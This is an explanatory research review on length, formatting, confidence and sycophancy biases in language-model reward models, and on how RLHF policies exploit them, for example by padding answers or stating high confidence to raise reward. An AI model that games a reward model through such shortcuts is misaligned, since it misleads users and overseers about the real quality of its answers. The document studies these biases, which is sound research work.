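These results don't transfer directly to length, because length is a much weaker cue than those in these experiments. Always picking the longer answer is right for only 56% to 63% of pairs in the datasets Singhal and colleagues studied. Starvation doesn't affect the pairs this rule gets wrong. If the rule scores the wrong answer three points higher, that pair has 20 times as much influence on training as a pair where it scores the right answer three points higher. Starvation could still slow the learning of other features from pairs where the longer answer won, but it is unlikely to prevent the model from learning them.

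Simplicity bias may matter more early in training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves, for a simplified network, that a spurious feature with a much lower noise-to-signal ratio than the intended feature determines almost all of the output early in training, even if the intended feature predicts the label better. This connects the two mechanisms, since noise in the quality feature makes length more useful as evidence and also lets the network learn length first. The early stage could be most of a reward model's training, because Singhal and colleagues usually stopped after one or two passes through the data, when accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising.

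Theory also indicates how strong the simple feature must be. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the spurious feature is learned faster at the start if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and intended features. If $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the right label, as the form of the condition suggests, length would need to be almost nine times as strong a feature as quality to win the race on WebGPT, and about four times as strong on RLCD. That is possible if quality is very hard to detect, but a slight surplus of long winners does not guarantee it.

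Proxy use and simplicity bias are harder to separate by experiment than by definition. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found in image data that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises. A dataset in which the longer response wins more often may therefore encourage both mechanisms.

### Confident predictions follow length

Singhal and colleagues tracked individual preference pairs through training to find where length bias comes from. They trained reward models for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded the model's confidence in each pair, defined as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A negative value means the model ranks the pair wrongly. They then averaged each pair's confidence across those passes, grouped pairs with similar averages, and checked how often the longer answer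 was the preferred one in each group.

Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs throughout training, so the models learned little from those pairs. When a model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, whether it was right or wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

The researchers concluded that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may disproportionately affect training. They also suggested that reward models develop strong length bias because they cannot find clear features in most of the data. The first idea resembles simplicity bias, and the second is close to proxy use.

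The pattern fits both explanations. In the worked example, the score has a correlation of 0.80 with length, so its most confident mistakes would also be mostly pairs in which a short answer was better. The large number of pairs near zero supports one premise of proxy use, that these models poorly detected whatever the raters were responding to. But noisy labels would have the same effect, because no model can learn to predict choices that are partly random.

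Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its accuracy was similarly modest, at 68%, but its scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3. So the direction of the bias depends on the task and the data, as we would expect under either mechanism, and reward models have no built-in bias toward long answers.

### Changing the training data

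A more direct test is to change the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- To balance the data, they discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at each size of length difference, in steps of 10 tokens.
- To remove easy examples, they kept roughly half the pairs, choosing those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.
- To add mismatched pairs, they took an answer that had lost its original comparison and labelled it better than a winning answer to a different prompt. This rewards the model for checking that an answer fits its question. These pairs increased the size of the dataset by 25%.

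They measured accuracy on held-out pairs. To measure the correlation between score and length, they sampled eight new answers to each prompt and compared those answers with one another.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy | WebGPT: correlation | Stack Exchange: accuracy | Stack Exchange: correlation | RLCD: accuracy | RLCD: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
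| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the model used length as a proxy, since it had learned little else that helped. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, which may account for some of the loss. On Stack Exchange, the model trained on balanced data remained well above chance, so it had found other features to use.

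*Reward Bias Substitution* cites similar results from Bu and colleagues (2025). Balancing the data made scores less dependent on length but lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where length mattered and raters preferred the longer answer, because the reward model had been getting useful information from length.

In RLCD, by contrast, balancing only lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer helped to predict the label in the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias may be harder to remove than the imbalance in the data. Simplicity bias could explain the result, but so could a learned preference for detail. The better answers in RLCD were written to be helpful, so they may contain more detail than worse answers of the same length. A model that learned to reward detail would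 still give long answers higher scores, because new answers with more detail also tend to be longer.

The mismatched pairs provide the best evidence that the model relied too much on length. They halved the correlation on WebGPT, from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose by one percentage point. If the original model had made the best use of length, such a large reduction should have made its predictions worse, unless the new pairs also taught it to judge quality better. The gain in accuracy is too small to show that they did, since the test set has only about 1,600 pairs.

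The formula for the best linear predictor gives a rough estimate of the excess reliance on length. For normally distributed quantities, a cue that ranks a share $p$ of pairs correctly has a correlation of $\sin(\pi(p-\tfrac12))$ with whatever the labels measure. On WebGPT, that correlation is 0.18 for the length rule, which is right 55.7% of the time, and 0.35 for the original reward model. If a model of that accuracy makes the best use of length, its scores should therefore have a correlation of $0.18/0.35 \approx 0.50$ with length. The same calculation gives about 0.50 for Stack Exchange and RLCD.

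The measured correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. By this estimate, proxy use could explain nearly all of the correlation on Stack Exchange, but not on WebGPT or RLCD. The comparison is approximate because Singhal and colleagues measured the correlations on newly sampled answers. If length varied more relative to quality in those answers than in the dataset, even an ideal predictor's scores would correlate more strongly with length.

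### A preference for length when the winners are shorter

Li and colleagues trained a standard reward model on Skywork-Preference-80K, a dataset in which the preferred answers are shorter on average (623 tokens including the prompt, compared with 707 for the rejected answers). Yet on a separate benchmark, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with length. Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry objective itself tends to make models learn simple patterns of this kind.

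This looks like an odd example of simplicity bias. Simplicity bias makes a network exaggerate a cue in its training data, and the obvious cue here was that shorter answers win. Simplicity bias does not explain why the network would learn to prefer longer ones.

A minority of very long rejected answers could raise the rejected average even if the longer answer won most comparisons. Longer answers might also win when the two answers are otherwise similar, and a good predictor would then give length a positive weight despite the averages. The benchmark's longer answers may also be better, and the 0.533 doesn't adjust for quality.

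The reward model may also have started with the bias. Li and colleagues built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been through preference training, so its internal features could have linked length with quality before it saw any Skywork pairs. Training a base model, which has had no preference training, on the same pairs would help settle this. The result shows that a reward model's scores can rise with length without a surplus of long winners in the final dataset, but it does not show which mechanism is responsible.

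### Smaller and larger models

If length stands in for a poor view of quality, more capable models should need it less. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found evidence of this in DPO's implicit reward. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, sampled summaries $y$ for new posts $x$, and fitted a straight line to the implicit reward as a function of length:

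$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

Length explained much more of the variation in implicit reward for the one-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when a stronger KL penalty kept the model closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on simpler features when its capacity is limited or the penalty is strong.

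Proxy use alone could produce the effect of size. In the worked example, reducing the error variance from 16 to 4 lowers the share of the score's variance that length explains from 65% to 35%. The effect of the KL penalty fits simplicity bias better if a tightly constrained model learns only the easiest feature, but the regression does not test this directly.

Some of the relationship may also come from arithmetic. The left side of the equation is a sum over tokens, and this sum is positive on average for text sampled from the trained model. Longer summaries can therefore accumulate more implicit reward even if the model has no preference for length.

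Research on classifiers has found the opposite effect of model size. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) simulated data in which a spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples and was much less noisy than the intended feature. Making the model larger lowered its average error but raised its error on the group it handled worst. When the researchers removed the spurious feature, making the model larger no longer raised its worst-group error.

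The two findings may be compatible. A larger model can judge quality better, so it has less need to rely on length. But it can also memorise the exceptions to a simple rule, so training does less to correct the rule. There is little evidence on the effect of size in reward models. Singhal and colleagues found that accuracy improved only slightly from 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the larger models were probably not much better at judging quality.

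### Memorising the exceptions

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested directly whether reward models memorise exceptions. They used two collections of human preferences: the PRISM dataset, which is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' method of the same name, with 57,900 pairs, and Community Alignment, with 137,000. From each they drew 25 overlapping subsets and trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on every one. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was left out of five, so they could compare models that had seen a pair with models that had not:

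$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l)\mid \text{seen}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l)\mid \text{unseen}\big]$$

A high value means the models predict the choice well only after training on it. The researchers then described each answer by 84 features, including length, complexity, politeness and emotion, and fitted a model to find which differences between answers were associated with memorisation.

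Differences in length and complexity influenced the reward models' predictions more for unseen pairs than for seen ones. The models usually got an unseen pair right if the longer or more complex answer had won, but they had to memorise the result if it had lost. In a separate analysis of PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs likewise tended to have short winning answers, sometimes a single word.

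Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation. Some of it is reasonable, because a model can recall the choice for a pair it has seen but has to rely on general rules for a new one. They did not estimate how much a good predictor should rely on length for new pairs, so they have not shown simplicity bias. Still, their finding is consistent with it. Length is too weak a cue to fit every pair in preference data, so a model with simplicity bias would learn a simple rule and store the exceptions.

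Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models benefited most from seeing pairs where the user strongly preferred one answer. They consider this a waste, since an ideal model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and save memorisation for close ones. The training objective in PRISM used the strength of the preference, which may have encouraged this pattern. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the models had no direct access to preference strength.

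Length was not the strongest influence on memorisation in PRISM. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of some of them. This complicates the case for either mechanism, because a reward model that favours a popular chatbot's style will also appear to reward length if that chatbot writes long answers.

A smaller version of the experiment with three-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions. The measurements for unseen pairs are noisy because each comes from only five models, and the analysis finds associations rather than causes.

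## What do controlled rewrites show about length, lists and confident tone?

Long answers tend to contain more facts, lists and caveats, so a correlation between score and length may not reflect length itself. To isolate length, researchers have a language model rewrite an answer at a different length while changing as little else as possible. They then use the reward model to score both versions, which form a counterfactual pair.

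Reading answers and guessing which behaviours a reward model rewards is a poor substitute for controlled rewrites. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of answers that a reward model had scored and asked it which behaviours explained the difference in scores. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations changed the score in the predicted direction both times.

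### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when an answer gains that feature and nothing else changes:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big]$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the same answer with and without the feature. A dataset normally contains only one of them, so a language model has to write the other, and it often makes unrequested changes.

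Reber and colleagues used film reviews to demonstrate that a rewrite can change more than the attribute being tested. They added spelling mistakes to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the openings. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward score. One misspelt review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, so the two-point difference can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

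Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o gave the review a vowel opening again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as it should. For an answer $y$ that is short to begin with, the method measures the effect of length as

$$r\big(x,\,\text{long}(y)\big) - r\big(x,\,\text{short}(\text{long}(y))\big)$$

where "long" and "short" are instructions to lengthen or shorten the text and change nothing else. If the answer is long to begin with, GPT-4o shortens it first and then lengthens it.

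The second rewrite greatly reduces the measured effect of length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly sampled answers from ELI5, a collection of informal explanations, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. When each original is compared with its rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher five times, and the average gap is 0.002.

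Eight examples are a small sample, but the full results show the same pattern. For several leading reward models, RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of the average scores of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Singhal and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing answers to the same prompt, but those answers still differed in content and polish.

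RATE assumes that GPT-4o is as likely to make an unrequested change when adding a feature as when removing it, and that this change adds the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature. The first assumption is reasonable for spelling but doubtful for length. GPT-4o can only lengthen an answer by adding something, perhaps an example or a reason, and can only shorten it by taking something out, so these changes don't cancel. RATE can therefore remove the effect of general tidying, but it still measures length together with the added content.

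Fixed rules can replace the language model in making the rewrites. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues used simple substitutions to neutralise wordiness, formatting or tone in preferred answers. Several kinds of edit changed the score gap considerably, and some reversed the ranking. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even these edits may occasionally alter useful information.

### Comparing reward models with people

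Human judgments can serve as a check on reward models, because people should also prefer the longer version if its extra content is useful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to make 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o wrote the answers and the rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

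The researchers calculated two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to $y'$, the version with more of the feature, than to $y$. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model prefers $y'_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human majority's choice. People may prefer the same versions as the reward model, so a high skew isn't necessarily an error.

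When the rewrites differed in length, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. This is good evidence that these reward models favor length more than readers do. The bias is hard to explain by longer answers being preferred more often in the training data, because Li and colleagues found that the preferred answers in Skywork are shorter on average.

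However, the human judgements on length were inconsistent. Excluding ties and split votes left 89 pairs, and the published agreement rate implies that the three judges were unanimous on only 14 of them. No model could predict such votes reliably, so miscalibration is not very informative for length. The gap in skew is more convincing, because random voting would have moved the human figure towards 50%.

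The result also applies to answers that were already quite full. GPT-4o wrote each answer to be as helpful as possible before lengthening it. People might welcome extra length in an answer that was too brief.

For lists, the reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often. Miscalibration was about 15%, the lowest of the five features.

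People had also favoured structure in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models' preference was stronger, at 89.5%, but people showed the same strong preference when the two versions had roughly the same content. The reward models therefore seem to have learned what people like rather than exaggerated the milder preference in the training data, so shortcut learning explains the preference for length better than the preference for lists.

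Even so, miscalibration is bound to be low when people and reward models both strongly prefer the same thing. If each picked the structured version 89.5% of the time but their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The observed miscalibration of 15% is not much lower, so the reward models may have learned that people like lists without learning when a list is useful.

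The reward models penalized jargon much less than people did. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, close to chance, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. In the Skywork training data, by contrast, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer in the pair contained it, perhaps because technical terms often accompany expert answers.

The reward models preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and miscalibration exceeded 50% for both vagueness and jargon. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language processing research, so those judgments were expert but not independent.

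Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the five features correlated with preference in the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the features overall, and +0.36 for a reward model, which had a moderate tendency to score responses with these features higher. Lists were an exception, because people liked them too.

### Bold text, emojis and polish

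Earlier work had tested formatting without asking people to judge the same pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a formatting pattern from answers that contained it and counted how often a model preferred the original, using 200 pairs for each pattern. The table gives the results for three reward models and for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, with ties counted as half a win.

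| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |

Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased model to score close to 50%. That standard is too strict if formatting helps readers, and the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose structured answers almost nine times out of ten. The reward models' scores also depend on the kind of formatting. FsfairX strongly favours bold text but marks emojis down, which Zhang and colleagues say is consistent with the patterns in its training data.

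OffsetBias shows how hard it is to tell whether a bias has been removed. Its developers fine-tuned the reward model FsfairX to remove several biases, including length bias, but the model's preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found that its length bias also fell less than it first appeared to.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether changing the training data would create a preference for formatting. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed all pairs that contained the formatting pattern. They then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in that pattern and labelled the formatted answer as better.

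| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Evidently, a reward model can learn a strong preference from very few examples if nothing in the data contradicts them. Length is a much less consistent cue in natural preference data, where the longer answer is often rejected.

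Zhang and colleagues' reward model slightly preferred bold text even when its preference data contained none. It may have inherited this preference from the chat model it was built on, just as Li and colleagues' reward model may have inherited a preference for length.

Style matters most when the difference in quality is subtle. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a 70-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. The model chose the better answer 92.8% of the time when that answer was also more stylish, but only 52.4% when the worse answer was. For two smaller models, accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and from 88% to 50%.

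On RewardBench, an older benchmark, the large model did almost equally well whether the better answer was longer (96.7%) or shorter (95.7%). The answers there probably differ more clearly in quality. If so, this result supports the idea that the model uses length as a proxy for quality when quality is hard to judge.

Polish can also mislead reward models when answers differ little in length. *HARVE* (2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a benchmark that pairs 1,203 good answers with flawed ones that imitate quality. In its professional part, the flawed answers are only 1% longer on average. Three reward models tested on the benchmark chose the good answer over the flawed one 72% to 80% of the time.

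### Reward models that penalise padding

In the arithmetic test from *One Bias After Another*, a language model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Five reward models chose between the incorrect solution and each version of the correct one.

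| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer | Picks the padded correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It did well on the padded answers only because the longer answer happened to be correct, and it would presumably have preferred a padded incorrect answer too.

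The four newer models were much better at arithmetic, and all of them penalised padding. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for long answers, which may explain the overcorrection. Padding may also have made the solutions harder to follow or introduced mistakes, so some of the penalty may be deserved, but preferring an incorrect answer for that reason is still an error.

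These results appear to conflict with those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that Skywork models scored longer versions higher. But they tested an earlier generation of those models on everyday questions and asked GPT-4o only to make the answers longer, whereas padding in the arithmetic test nearly tripled the length. The direction of length bias may depend on the model, the task or the amount of padding, and the two studies don't show which of these mattered.

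Skywork-Llama-8B penalised padding in a controlled arithmetic test, yet its scores on a general benchmark correlated positively with length (0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). Skywork's correlation may arise because longer answers on that benchmark tend to be better, or because the model treats padding differently outside arithmetic.

Correlations were smaller when the researchers compared 64 answers to the same prompt. On general requests, the absolute correlation averaged 0.10 across the five models. The original reward models of Singhal and colleagues, which also compared answers to the same prompt, had correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The prompts were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that recent reward models depend much less on length.

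### Confident and hesitant answers

Stated confidence is easier to isolate than length, because researchers can add it without changing a word of the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to each answer. They compared the two versions using one ordinary reward model and the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO. In both cases, the high-confidence version consistently received the higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad.

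When Leng and colleagues attached a high confidence score to the worse answer and a low one to the better answer, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often. Ordinary preference data rarely contain such scores, so the models probably didn't learn this preference from them. They may have learned to favour confident wording and applied the same preference to numbers.

Leng and colleagues also asked language models to rate their own confidence on multiple-choice questions. The ratings were spread across the scale before preference training and concentrated near the top afterwards. We would expect this if the policy had exploited the reward model's preference, but comparing models before and after training doesn't rule out other causes.

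*One Bias After Another* tested hesitant wording. The researchers compared direct answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", using questions from four benchmarks. They argued that a reward model that knows the subject should rank the versions like this:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect})$$

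Reward models often violated this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the incorrect one was direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

The bias against hedged answers was especially strong on arithmetic. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were incorrect, it scored the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time.

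Reward models did not always penalise hedging. On a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of an incorrect answer 62.6% of the time. It was more likely to prefer direct wording on questions it could answer correctly, so its preference partly reflected its accuracy.

Some expressions of uncertainty can raise the score. He et al. searched the reward model RM-Mistral-7B for suspicious preferences and found six. The model rewarded padding, polished style and assertive wording, but also precise statements of uncertainty, such as adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an estimate. Reward models may therefore respond more to signs of expertise than to certainty. A policy can add such signs in a few words, so training could favor them if it penalized long answers.

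### Sycophancy and the limits of a single direction

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and reward models slightly less often. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models' choices still often differed from people's in individual cases, with a miscalibration rate of 40.6%.

*One Bias After Another* used questions with known answers instead of human preferences. For each reward model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the reward model chose that answer.

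| Reward model | Agrees with an incorrect suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Some of these errors have causes other than deference to the user. On 10.7% of questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the correct answer when there was no suggestion but rejected it when the user suggested it. Changing the prompt evidently disrupted its choices in other ways too. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it accepted nearly all correct suggestions and most incorrect ones.

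The researchers then asked whether each bias corresponded to a single direction in the reward model's internal features. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the last layer turns into a score. They averaged $h$ over answers with the feature and over answers without it, and took the difference between the two averages. After scaling this difference to length one, they had a direction $p$ and could remove it:

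$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

If removing one direction from a model shrinks a bias and the model still ranks other answers well, that direction captures most of the bias. This was often true of length, hedging and answer position. Removing the length direction from DeBERTa reduced its accuracy on padded correct answers from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to guessing, so its choices had depended almost entirely on length.

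Sycophancy was harder to separate from correctness. Whenever removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with incorrect suggestions, it also made the model less likely to accept correct ones, or worse in some other way. This is probably because users are often right, so agreement with the user is evidence that an answer is correct.

*One Bias After Another* also treats sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles as too complex for one direction. The researchers measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This supports the concern from the memorisation experiments that a reward model can appear to reward length when it is rewarding the style of a wordy chatbot.

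Biases are classed as simple or complex by how well a linear edit works on them, not by whether the feature is spurious. Answer position and length are both in the simple group, although length sometimes contributes to an answer's quality and its position in a list of options never does. Agreement with the user is in the complex group, but it is still a shortcut, because it works when users are right and fails when they are mistaken.

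## How much of the growth in length comes from the reward model?

A reward model that overrates long answers makes a policy's answers longer only if training exploits this bias. Singhal and colleagues tested this with policies built on Llama-7B. When they changed the reward model but kept the training algorithm the same, one policy's answers did not grow and another's became shorter than before training. This is good evidence that the reward model caused much of the growth. But answers also get longer in training that uses no reward model, so growth alone does not show that a reward model has learned a shortcut.

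### Reward gains at equal length

The researchers trained a policy with PPO on each of their three datasets. They sorted answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average scores within each group. Weighting each group $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$, out of $N$ in total, gives the part of the reward gain that does not depend on a shift to longer answers:

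$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |

On WebGPT, 98% of the rise in score came with a move to longer answers. Training produced few other changes that raised the score. The 98% is a share of the rise in score, not of the rise in length, so it doesn't mean that the reward model caused 98% of the extra words.

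Like the regressions on human votes, this method credits length with any useful content that comes with it.

The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The total gain also differs between the paper's tables, with one giving 0.82 and another implying 0.70.

On Stack Exchange, the answers had little room to grow because they already averaged 203 tokens and the researchers cut them off at about 256. The policy therefore had to raise its score in other ways. The final average of 257 reflects the cutoff, so it doesn't show how long the answers would have become without one.

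On WebGPT, answers were limited to 156 tokens in training and 256 in testing. The trained policy averaged 230 tokens, longer than any answer that earned a reward during training. An answer cut off at the limit has no ending, so training may have weakened the policy's tendency to stop. Some of the extra length may come from this cutoff rather than from the reward model's preference for longer answers.

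### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that looked only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward peaks at a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack Exchange. A further comparison method samples eight answers from the policy before training and keeps the longest. The table gives each method's average answer length in tokens and its win rate against that policy.

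| Method | WebGPT: length | WebGPT: wins | RLCD: length | RLCD: wins | Stack Exchange: length | Stack Exchange: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 230 | 58% | 94 | 63% | 257 | 58% |
| Length-only reward | 118 | 56% | 98 | 64% | 252 | 59% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 163 | 51% | 248 | 58% |
| Longest of eight | 141 | 48% | 117 | 52% | 249 | 57% |

The learned reward did no better than a formula that ignores an answer's content. On WebGPT, it added another 112 tokens and two points in win rate, but with 500 test prompts, a two-point difference could easily be chance.

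The judges were OpenAI language models used in place of people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may favour length themselves. Such a bias can't explain the whole result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length evidently changed the content too. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy added description instead. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were much longer but won less often, which fits this explanation.

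### A stronger KL penalty

Tripling $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing every score by three. When Singhal and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.12, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230. The stronger penalty removed 110 of the 130 tokens that training had added at the lower weight.

The penalty did not help the policy find other kinds of improvement. Length still accounted for about 85% of the remaining reward gain on WebGPT, and judges preferred the standard policy's answers 55% of the time. The penalty limits how much the policy can change, but it does not affect which changes the reward model favours.

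On the other two datasets, the stronger penalty hardly changed the length. RLCD answers averaged 97 tokens instead of 94, and Stack Exchange answers averaged 250 instead of 257, though the length limit may hide a difference on Stack Exchange. The researchers also tried rescaling the rewards, excluding long answers from training and subtracting a penalty for length. Every run that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the starting policy, so they looked for the main cause in the reward model.

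### The same algorithm with a different reward model

Singhal and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained reward models on altered preference data, then used each one to train a new policy. The table shows the correlation between score and length for each reward model, along with the average length of the policy's answers.

| Reward model's training data | WebGPT: correlation | WebGPT: length | Stack Exchange: correlation | Stack Exchange: length | RLCD: correlation | RLCD: length |
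|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 100 | – | 203 | – | 59 |
| Original | 0.72 | 230 | 0.55 | 257 | 0.67 | 94 |
| Balanced by length | −0.13 | not reported | −0.09 | 148 | 0.62 | 82 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 0.35 | 139 | 0.37 | 256 | 0.43 | 112 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 0.67 | 141 | 0.31 | 244 | 0.57 | 97 |

The clearest result came from Stack Exchange, where balancing the data removed the reward model's preference for length and the policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148. Judges still preferred these answers to the standard policy's much longer ones 57% of the time. If the training algorithm lengthened answers regardless of the reward, they would not have shrunk. PPO also did not lengthen answers when it was run against the harmlessness reward model, whose scores fell with length.

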